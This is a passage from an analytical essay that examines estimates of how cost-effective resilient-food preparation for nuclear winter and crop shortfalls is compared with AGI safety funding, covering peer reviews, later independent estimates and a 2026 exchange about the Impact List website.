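| Alex Bates | Cost-effectiveness analysis | 40 | 50 | 90 |
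| Anca Hanea | Probabilistic modelling | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| Scott Janzwood | Science policy | 65 | Not rated | 80 |

The average overall rating is 62, but it means little because the three reviewers were judging different things. Hanea had no experience with catastrophic risk and took the cited literature on trust. Janzwood considered himself unqualified to judge the modelling, and disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had sat on his dissertation committee. Only Bates went through the economics in detail, and he was by far the most critical, though he still doubted he would ever read a paper more relevant to global priorities.

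### Eight answers and one expert

Bates objected to using eight survey responses, two of them from the paper's own authors, as inputs to the Monte Carlo model, though he had no major complaint about using such a model. Several other inputs came from earlier papers by Denkenberger and Pearce, so in his view they rested on the opinions of two of the eight respondents. He suggested rerunning the survey with more people, or at least testing the result without the responses from the authors and others associated with ALLFED.

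According to the authors' reply to Hanea, each of the model's 32,000 runs uses one survey response picked at random, rather than a value drawn from a smooth curve fitted to all the responses. With eight responses, one person's answer to a question is used in about 4,000 runs. As Bates noted, what the paper labels the 5th percentile can therefore simply be the lowest of eight answers.

*Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023) did not take up the proposal to drop the authors' survey answers. Dropping them might not have hurt the authors' case, since Denkenberger's 2018 answers were below the mean and leaving him out could have raised the estimate. The small sample is the more serious problem, and surveying more people would have been an easy way to reduce it.

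Bates described the E model as another survey, whose only respondent, Sandberg, was also a co-author. Bates thought Sandberg had probably seen the earlier survey's results before choosing his own numbers, and that an agricultural economist would have been better placed to estimate some of them. The authors answered that they had not shown Sandberg the S model's inputs, but acknowledged that a few influential early works could anchor everyone's estimates in such a small field.

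Sandberg's numbers support that answer. In 2018 he had differed sharply from the survey on the 10% shortfalls, so he was unlikely to have been copying. But the agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence than it looks, since both assume logarithmic returns. Hanea noted that nobody had tested the structure of the model. The authors replied that it was broader than the one they had used in 2017. The broader structure is an improvement, but it doesn't show how the results would change under a different one.

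### AGI safety as the yardstick

The paper's main result is a ratio, and Bates could not tell how much of it came from the merits of resilient foods and how much from the model of AGI safety. Mediocre work on resilient foods would look excellent if the AGI safety work it was compared with was poor enough. Resilient foods could even do net harm and still rank higher if AGI safety did more harm. The authors had set negative effects aside because they saw no obvious reason for these to affect one cause more than the other. Bates wanted them to compare each programme with doing nothing beyond existing efforts.

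The authors defended the comparison with AGI safety as a way to attract new money to resilient foods, not to take it from AGI safety. They pointed out that one of their figures showed an absolute result, the gain in far-future potential per dollar, and conceded that they could have presented their findings more simply.

In absolute terms, the median estimate is that each dollar of a $100 million programme would save about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the potential value of humanity's future, or about 2% for the whole programme. The paper compared this with an estimate of $200 trillion per world saved for the last dollar that Open Philanthropy would spend, and concluded that resilient foods were about 10,000 times as cost-effective. Its figures actually give 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹⁴, or 40,000 times.

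Either grantmakers have overlooked an extraordinary opportunity or some of the inputs are much too generous. The ratio to AGI safety can't show which, because if resilient foods are only several times as cost-effective as AGI safety, then AGI safety in the model must also be thousands of times better than that last dollar. Bates had asked the authors to show that their AGI model matched people's actual reasons for funding AGI safety, and this comparison suggests that it may not.

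The comparison also relied on the assumption that nuclear war and AGI are independent, which both Bates and Hanea questioned. The authors agreed that this was a simplification but left the matter to future work. AI might become part of nuclear command systems, for example, and a war might destroy the factories that make advanced chips. Timing also links the two risks, and Denkenberger had acknowledged in 2017 that resilient foods would be moot if AGI came soon. A plan modeled as useful for 20 years would provide only about a quarter of that protection if AGI transformed the world after five.

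Bates thought economics editors would reject a paper that projected benefits this far ahead without discounting them. Many philosophers refuse to value a person's welfare less because that person lives later, but Bates noted that this is only one component of a discount rate. The authors again called discounting valuable future work. The choice of rate matters greatly when resilient foods are compared with doing nothing, because at 1% a year a benefit 1,000 years away is worth about 1/21,000 of the same benefit now. It matters much less to the ratio between resilient foods and AGI safety, since discounting shrinks the value of the far future for both. With a high enough rate, only the present generation would count, and Denkenberger's case for resilient foods is stronger on that basis.

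### What $86 million would buy

Bates understood the authors to expect that about $86 million of preparation would offset some 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, which he called "prima facie absurd". He found no allowance for spreading the knowledge or for the raw materials to grow the food. The model also seemed to him to assume that distribution chains would survive the war and that a working supply of resilient food would be ready to replace farming.

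The authors replied that the figure covered only research and planning before the disaster. They said spending afterwards would be separate, and probably much lower than the cost of stored food. This is a fair explanation of how a small sum could have a large effect, since governments and companies would pay to convert the mills. But the authors did not say who would move the food if fuel depots and railways were gone. They conceded that "this estimate from the published work is likely low" and said they had since revised it upwards, but gave no new figure. They also noted that their probability left out some kinds of war, and that including these would have the opposite effect on cost-effectiveness.

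How much the concession weakens their case depends on another of Bates's objections. He took the $86 million to be the price of inventing the foods. If so, there would be no benefit until the last dollar was spent, and it would make no sense to talk about the value of a marginal dollar. The authors answered that the money paid for separate pieces of research, planning and piloting, some of them cheap, and that ALLFED had made significant progress in the preceding year just by working out which foods to prioritise.

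They were right that resilient foods are not a single invention, since many are already on sale. But Bates also asked why they had not tested other curves, and they had no answer. If returns were linear, the next dollar spent on resilient foods would be worth the same as the average dollar. In the 2018 results, the next dollar's advantage over AGI safety would then fall from 300 times to 15 times.

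If full preparation really costs $860 million and about $1 million has already been spent, logarithmic returns mean that the first $86 million would still buy ln(86)/ln(860), or about two-thirds, of the benefit. The next dollar would be worth only about a third less than if full preparation cost $86 million. With linear returns, the first $86 million would buy a tenth of the benefit, and if the benefit comes only at the end, it would buy nothing. The higher cost is therefore a minor correction if returns are logarithmic, as the model assumes, but a severe one in the other two cases.

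Bates also couldn't find in the paper the chance that no nuclear war would happen while the plans were useful. At the published average risk of about 0.6% a year, the chance of 20 years without a nuclear war is 0.994²⁰, or about 89%. Preparation would most likely never be needed for its main purpose, which is normal for insurance but worth telling a donor.

### How many inputs would have to be wrong

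The authors called their result robust because reversing it would take pessimistic values for the three to five most important inputs at once. Bates thought this count was a clever way to present uncertainty, but it works only if the input ranges are wide enough. If the true value of one important input is well beyond its supposed worst case, fewer changes might be enough to reverse the result.

He could have chosen a better example. The pessimistic probability of nuclear war was 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, about 1 in 21,000, and few people would argue for a lower one. The authors explained that it was the 5th percentile after 49 more years of peace, so it was already an extreme case. The ranges for how well preparation would work are much easier to doubt, because they came from so few people.

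A reversal is also more likely than the count of three to five suggests, because the inputs are related and could all be near their worst values together. Someone who expects governments to mishandle the response will probably lower their estimate of the benefit of preparation and raise their estimate of its cost. Sempere did both in 2021, using the earlier model, and ended up at even odds on whether the next dollar would do more good in resilient foods or in AGI safety.

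Some of the S model's robustness comes from the 10% shortfalls, which would still provide about half the benefit if nuclear war were ruled out. That half of the benefit depends on an economic argument that critics had questioned since 2017.

### Food prices in a 10% shortfall

In 2017 a reader asked Denkenberger why, if the world lost a tenth of its harvest, foods grown without sunlight would be cheaper than farming more land or switching to crops with more calories per dollar. Denkenberger and Pearce had listed more farmland and higher yields among the ways to feed everyone in such a year.

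Denkenberger answered that in a 10% shortfall the new products would mainly feed animals. Fish farms already used feed made from bacteria that live on natural gas. People could first extract whatever was edible from crop residues, then break the remaining fibre down into sugar and give what was left to livestock. Pigs could eat food waste collected by cities. Mushrooms could grow on logging residues, and animals could eat the leftovers. He estimated that crop residues alone could save or produce more than 10% of the world's current food consumption.

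This is a better answer than the phrase "resilient foods" suggests, because nobody has to persuade poor people to eat anything new. Every tonne of grain that animals don't eat becomes available to people and helps hold down the price. The substitutes also only need to be cheaper than grain at crisis prices.

Bates also argued that if producers could make these substitutes for less than the crisis price, they would earn exceptional profits, and the know-how could be worth billions of dollars to its inventor. He asked why companies would not develop it themselves. If they would, a donor's money would add little in a 10% shortfall. It might add less in a nuclear winter too, since the authors assumed that preparing for one was much like preparing for the other. Bates considered this the most serious conceptual problem to solve before anyone moved money from AGI safety to resilient foods, and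 he recommended a model of supply and demand. The authors' response did not discuss the problem.

They could have argued that markets prepare badly for rare events. If such an event has a 1% to 3% chance of happening each year, the range Denkenberger has used, a company would wait 33 to 100 years on average for its profits, and a government might then cap prices or ban exports. Competitors could also copy a good method once it was public. These are reasons to pay for research and published plans in advance, but they don't justify crediting donors with everything that feed companies would do anyway once grain prices tripled. The model needed an explicit estimate of how much those companies would do.

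Even if the share were 100%, the conclusion could still hold. Sandberg's 2018 figures had already made the shortfalls almost irrelevant, and the E model still gave 93% confidence for the 100 millionth dollar in 2022. But in that case, the confidence depends on one co-author's estimates of how a nuclear war would affect the long-term future and how much preparation would help.

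## Independent estimates, 2023 to 2026: government action and the long-term future

Some later estimates counted only the lives saved this century, so they didn't have to guess how much a war would damage the far future. In 2023 Stan Pinsent of the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which compares causes for donors, estimated that $23 million would pay for a pilot study of one resilient food. He expected the pilot to find the bottlenecks in scaling up production and make governments more likely to use the food, which would prevent 0.66% of famine deaths, or about 16 million, in a sun-blocking catastrophe. Pinsent put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1 in 4,000 a year. On average, he estimated, the pilot would avert about a tenth of a DALY (disability-adjusted life year, or one year of healthy life lost) per dollar, about 14 times as much as GiveWell's top charities. A few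 very good outcomes raised that average, and he gave the pilot a 53% chance of doing less good per dollar than those charities.

Almost all of the risk came from nuclear winter. Pinsent combined three estimates of the chance that a large nuclear war would cause one (60%, 9% and 0.04%) into 20%, close to their ordinary average. Vasco Grilo preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the estimates instead of adding them and so gives very low ones much more influence. He got 3.6%, which cut the result to about 2.5 times GiveWell. Pinsent replied that a figure in that range would be overconfident, since some experts thought nuclear winter almost inevitable and he had only three estimates. The small sample matters a great deal, because Grilo's method would give 28% without the 0.04% estimate.

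Grilo disclosed in a draft of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* (2024) that he worked for ALLFED as a contractor, though he was giving his own views. His estimates were nevertheless far less favourable to resilient foods than ALLFED's.

### Advocacy, rationing and trade

Pinsent's full report, in July 2024, recommended spending the money on policy advocacy instead. For about $1 million, two people could spend five years urging a government to prepare for a global food shortage. He estimated that this would avert 6,000 deaths in expectation, making it about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell charity. Success might mean a national response plan, a risk assessment or public money for research on resilient foods. His main inputs multiply as follows:

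11.3 million DALYs a year × 0.35% × 24% × 25 years ≈ 240,000 DALYs.

The 11.3 million is the expected yearly harm from sudden global cooling. A policy breakthrough in one country would remove 0.35% of that harm. The campaign had about a 24% chance of achieving a breakthrough, an estimate that came mostly from seven experts. Pinsent counted the equivalent of 25 years of full benefit because he expected the world to become less vulnerable to famine over the century.

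The 0.35% depends on how governments would manage the food they had. For cooling of 1 to 2.65°C, Pinsent assumed three possible outcomes:

| Government response | Probability | Share of humanity that dies |
|---|---|---|
| Countries adapt and keep trading food | 80% | 0% |
| Countries adapt but stop trading food | 18% | 3% |
| Countries neither adapt nor trade food | 2% | 6% |

Adapting means rationing, wasting less and giving animal feed to people. The expected death toll is 0.66% of humanity, or about 50 million people. More than four-fifths of those deaths come from scenarios in which countries adapt but stop trading.

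New foods hardly affect this result. Grilo calculated from Pinsent's model that a breakthrough affecting only new foods would avert less than 1% as many deaths as one that also improved adaptation and trade. The estimate of 30 times GiveWell is therefore evidence for planning how to share food, but little evidence about the value of seaweed or converted paper mills. Pinsent thought new foods would be decisive only if trade collapsed or the cooling was extreme, and that these conditions would also make it hard to build and run the factories.

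Grilo agreed that distribution mattered more. He put the chance that a nuclear war would leave the world unable to produce enough food for everyone at about 0.06% a year. When a reviewer objected that new foods would still help if trade stopped, Grilo answered that the extra food would not reach the poor importing countries that needed it. Another reader made a stronger case for new foods, arguing that governments that knew they could scale them up would have less reason to ban exports. This resembles Denkenberger's argument about preventing panic, and Pinsent's numbers show how valuable the effect would be if it were real. But it requires governments to know about the foods and trust them, which advocacy may achieve more cheaply than new factories or pilots.

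ALLFED replied that Pinsent had undervalued research, perhaps because he equated it with pilot studies. Much of the analysis he relied on came from research into food production and trade that ALLFED and similar groups had begun. ALLFED also counted moving crops and planting more land as resilient foods, and expected both to be important in milder disasters. By that definition, resilient foods include some of what Pinsent called adaptation.

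Pinsent agreed that advocacy needed research behind it and admitted that he might have taken ALLFED's theoretical work for granted. He still recommended that the next dollar go to advocacy. ALLFED's reply doesn't refute this, because the value of past research doesn't show how much another year of it would add. Donors may also find his advice hard to follow, because ALLFED does both kinds of work and Pinsent warned that a grant restricted to policy could free up its other money for research.

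### Nuclear war, soot and the lesson of 1815

In Pinsent's first report, nuclear winter accounted for over 95% of the risk. In the second, volcanoes were the main source of risk, and he put the chance of at least 1°C of cooling over land at about 1 in 400 a year. This made the case depend less on the disputed science of nuclear winter, since the geological record confirms that eruptions cool the planet.

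ALLFED thought Grilo had set the nuclear risk too low. He put the yearly chance of a war with at least 100 detonations in the United States, Russia or China at about 0.1%, while ALLFED cited published estimates of up to 1%. Grilo pointed out that the 1% referred to a launch, which need not lead to 100 detonations. ALLFED also expected far more detonations once a war began, because each side would want to use its land-based missiles and bombers before losing them.

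Pinsent reran his model for wars with over 1,000 detonations, and the 75th percentile of cooling rose from 0.66°C to 1.24°C. When he instead assumed much more soot from each burning city, it rose to 3°C, so the soot mattered more than the number of warheads. ALLFED objected that he had divided Reisner's soot estimates by 30, although Reisner's model could not reproduce real firestorms. Grilo replied that Denkenberger's own earlier work assumed only about 2% of the burning material becomes soot. Reisner had assumed that all the carbon in the fuel becomes soot, so Denkenberger's figure would justify dividing by 47. Grilo's reply is a good defence of the division, but it doesn't show that Reisner's simulated fires were intense enough.

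Grilo had his own objections to the new report and cut its result from about 33 times GiveWell's cost-effectiveness to 4 times. He tested the mortality figures against the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which cooled farmland by about 1°C. He read Pinsent's model as implying that about 3% of people would have died. Even with a generous allowance for unrecorded deaths, Grilo estimated that the eruption killed only 0.2% of Europeans. Pinsent replied that few people in 1815 depended on imported food, so a halt in trade would kill far more people today, and that nobody was counting deaths worldwide at the time. He added that crop damage rises much faster than cooling, and that Tambora was near the bottom of his range.

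Grilo's correction for mortality halved the cost-effectiveness, and another for falling poverty reduced it by about a quarter. His largest cut, a division by three, was a guess to allow for errors not yet found, because the estimate had already fallen to a tenth of its original value during his review. Without that cut, his corrections leave advocacy about 12 times as cost-effective as GiveWell.

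### Buhl's estimate of existential risk

In 2023, Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published an estimate that, unlike the figures above, tests Denkenberger's claim about the long-term future. She considered a series of increasingly large pilots costing $10 million to $100 million. She spent about 10 hours on the first version and another 5 to 10 revising it after comments from ALLFED, and warned that the estimate was very preliminary.

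Buhl estimated that nuclear war posed about a 0.18% existential risk this century. She gave the pilots a 15% to 60% chance of leaving governments or philanthropists with strong food plans, and thought such plans would remove 5% to 30% of the existential risk from a nuclear winter. She based both ranges on intuition. She estimated a cost of $260 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of existential risk averted, with a 70% interval of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion.

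The middle of each range gives a better result than that:

0.18% × 12% × 30% ≈ 0.0065%, or two-thirds of a basis point, for about $32 million.

That is roughly $50 million per basis point. The simulation was unstable and sometimes produced negative numbers, so Buhl ran it 11 times and took the median. The gap probably arises because runs with almost no benefit have an enormous cost per basis point, which raises the average. A factor of five is small compared with her interval, but it could affect whether the pilots look better or worse than AGI safety.

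Buhl thought ALLFED was about 100 times as optimistic as she was. They differed most on the existential risk from a full-scale nuclear war, which she put at 0.12% to 2% and ALLFED's survey respondents put at 1% to 90%. Her range includes the roughly 1% in Denkenberger's 2017 model, so her disagreement was mainly with the survey he adopted in 2018. She also left out the 10% shortfalls because she expected them to pose trivial existential risk.

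### Whether humanity would recover

Grilo's estimate of the risk was lower still. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* he multiplied a 1.3% yearly chance of a nuclear detonation in war by a 4.2% chance that the world could not then produce enough food, and by a one in a million chance that the shortage would cause human extinction. He combined the result with an even lower estimate from the history of wars to get 6 × 10⁻¹² a year, or about 1 in 170 billion.

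The one-in-a-million figure came from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A reader objected that this was the lifespan of species in general, not of species that were starving. Another pointed out that the final figure requires a lot of certainty, since anyone who gives even a 10% chance that the true yearly risk is above 0.001% must put the average risk at 0.0001% or more, about 170,000 times Grilo's figure. Grilo replied that he had already allowed for unknown dangers, but such a low number is hard to justify with so little evidence about large nuclear wars.

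He also estimated a 0.05% chance that the world would never fully recover, compared with Denkenberger's 0.3% to 30% in 2017. These are answers to different questions. Denkenberger asked whether survivors would rebuild civilization. Grilo supposed that everyone had died and asked whether another species as capable as humans would evolve during the billion years in which Earth remains habitable. He started from the 66 million years between the last mass extinction and the present, doubled it to allow for further extinctions, and treated the waiting time as exponential:

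e^(−1,000/132) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%.

Grilo added the doubling after a reader reminded him that more asteroids would come, and it raised his estimate almost 2,000-fold. With an average wait of 500 million years, the chance of no recovery would be 14%. That average can be estimated from only one case, and nobody would be here to observe it if humans had not evolved. Grilo acknowledged that he was ignoring this selection effect.

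The lack of easily reached fossil fuels is one of Denkenberger's reasons for doubting recovery. It would seriously hinder survivors in the next few centuries but matter much less to a new species tens of millions of years later, so Grilo's 0.05% cannot simply replace the earlier range.

Denkenberger's broader answer to low estimates of extinction risk, which he repeated in 2026, was that a catastrophe could still lead to totalitarianism or worse values in AGI. The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar objection to Grilo. Shulman agreed that nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone, but thought that a war that wrecked the NATO economies could put AGI in the hands of a dictatorship. This is a good reason to prevent nuclear war but a weaker one to prepare food, because feeding neutral countries would not restore the balance of power. Shulman would judge food preparation mainly by the lives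 it saved now.

### The estimates in one unit

These estimates are easier to compare as the cost of reducing existential risk by one microprobability, a one-in-a-million chance. A basis point is 100 microprobabilities.

| Estimate | Cost per microprobability |
|---|---|
| Resilient foods, Denkenberger and colleagues, from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar | $5,000 |
| Resilient foods, Denkenberger and colleagues, from 500 basis points per $1 billion | $20,000 |
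| AGI safety, Impact List | $1.2 million |
| AGI safety, Denkenberger's median for the 3 billionth dollar | $2.5 million |
| Resilient food pilots, Buhl | $2.6 million |

The first two rows should match, because Denkenberger and colleagues presented both figures as the same result in their response to the Unjournal's reviewers. But 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar is 2,000 basis points per billion dollars, not 500.

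Their figures also cover more than Buhl's, because they count any loss of far-future potential, while she estimated only existential risk. This difference explains some of the 130- to 520-fold gap between the estimates, but most of the gap probably comes from the survey's much higher estimates of harm.

Grilo's risk estimate would make resilient foods far less cost-effective than anything in the table. If $100 million halved a yearly risk of 6 × 10⁻¹² for 20 years, each microprobability would cost about $1.7 trillion. This figure counts only extinction, but no plausible improvement in the food plans could make up the difference.

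### The Impact List exchange of 2026

The AGI safety figure of $1.2 million comes from Impact List, a website that ranks philanthropists by the expected good their donations do. Its creator, Elliot Olds, announced it in *Introducing Impact List* (2026) and relied heavily on AI models for the estimates. The site first classed ALLFED as disaster relief. Denkenberger suggested using the AGI safety estimate instead, because the site's figure of $137 per life saved this century was close to CEARCH's result of about $170 for advocacy. He granted that outside analyses of ALLFED's long-term value were "closer to on par with AI Safety" than his own papers were.

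The gap between the two costs per life is larger than it looks because they use different units. Impact List counts 80 years of healthy life as one life, while Denkenberger got $170 by dividing GiveWell's $5,000 per life by 30. At CEARCH's estimate of 24,000 DALYs averted per $100,000, 80 years of healthy life cost about $330, or 2.4 times the figure for AGI safety. Denkenberger called 80 years per life unrealistic, and he was probably right for a typical death, but the comparison still needs the same unit on both sides.

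Olds then had two AI models assess ALLFED separately. Denkenberger thought the assessments had left out its long-term value and pointed the models to Buhl's estimate and Sempere's review. He added that Sempere had recently said he now respected ALLFED more. The site adopted Buhl's figure but assumed that a donation to a resilient-food organisation would do a third as much good per dollar as she had estimated, which implies $7.8 million per microprobability. The reasons included that Buhl had spent little time on the estimate and that she had modelled a large programme rather than an extra donation.

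Denkenberger replied in the comments on *Introducing Impact List* that the adjustment should go the other way, because ALLFED had received little money and was now planning much cheaper pilots, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions. If returns were logarithmic, he would be right about the direction. If the field had already spent $10 million, the next dollar would be worth about 2.2 times the average over a further $32 million. That would reduce Buhl's $2.6 million to $1.2 million, the same as the figure for AGI safety. But the result depends on the same untested assumption as his earlier ratios, and it does not allow for errors in a few days' work.

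He also accepted that the old estimates for the next dollar were out of date because the field had since spent more money, but he defended the estimates for spending hundreds of millions of dollars. AGI now seemed much closer, which could leave fewer years for food plans to be useful, but he thought the yearly risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics had risen. He also expected spending on AGI safety to far exceed the $3 billion in his model, which would make each further dollar there less valuable. He concluded that the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods relative to AGI safety had not changed much.

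These changes could cancel out. If shorter timelines cut the value of the plans to a quarter, expected spending on AGI safety would have to rise from $3 billion to $12 billion to restore the old ratio, assuming logarithmic returns. If the yearly risk of nuclear war had also doubled, spending would only have to rise to $6 billion. Neither scenario is far-fetched, but Denkenberger did not estimate how much each factor had changed. The calculation also assumes that the danger from AGI stays the same, though shorter timelines may be a reason to raise that estimate. His point about pandemics supports ALLFED's other work more than resilient foods, because a pandemic would not stop crops from growing.

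Denkenberger said that the site's $1.2 million agreed well with his older median of $2.5 million for AGI safety. But the site's figure fits poorly with his argument about spending. If expected spending had quadrupled and nothing else had changed, his model would now put the cost at $10 million, about eight times the site's figure. The site's estimate is rough and does not distinguish the value of the next dollar from that of the average dollar. If it is right, though, greater danger or better opportunities in AGI safety have offset any loss of value from extra spending, and resilient foods now compare less well with AGI safety than they did before.
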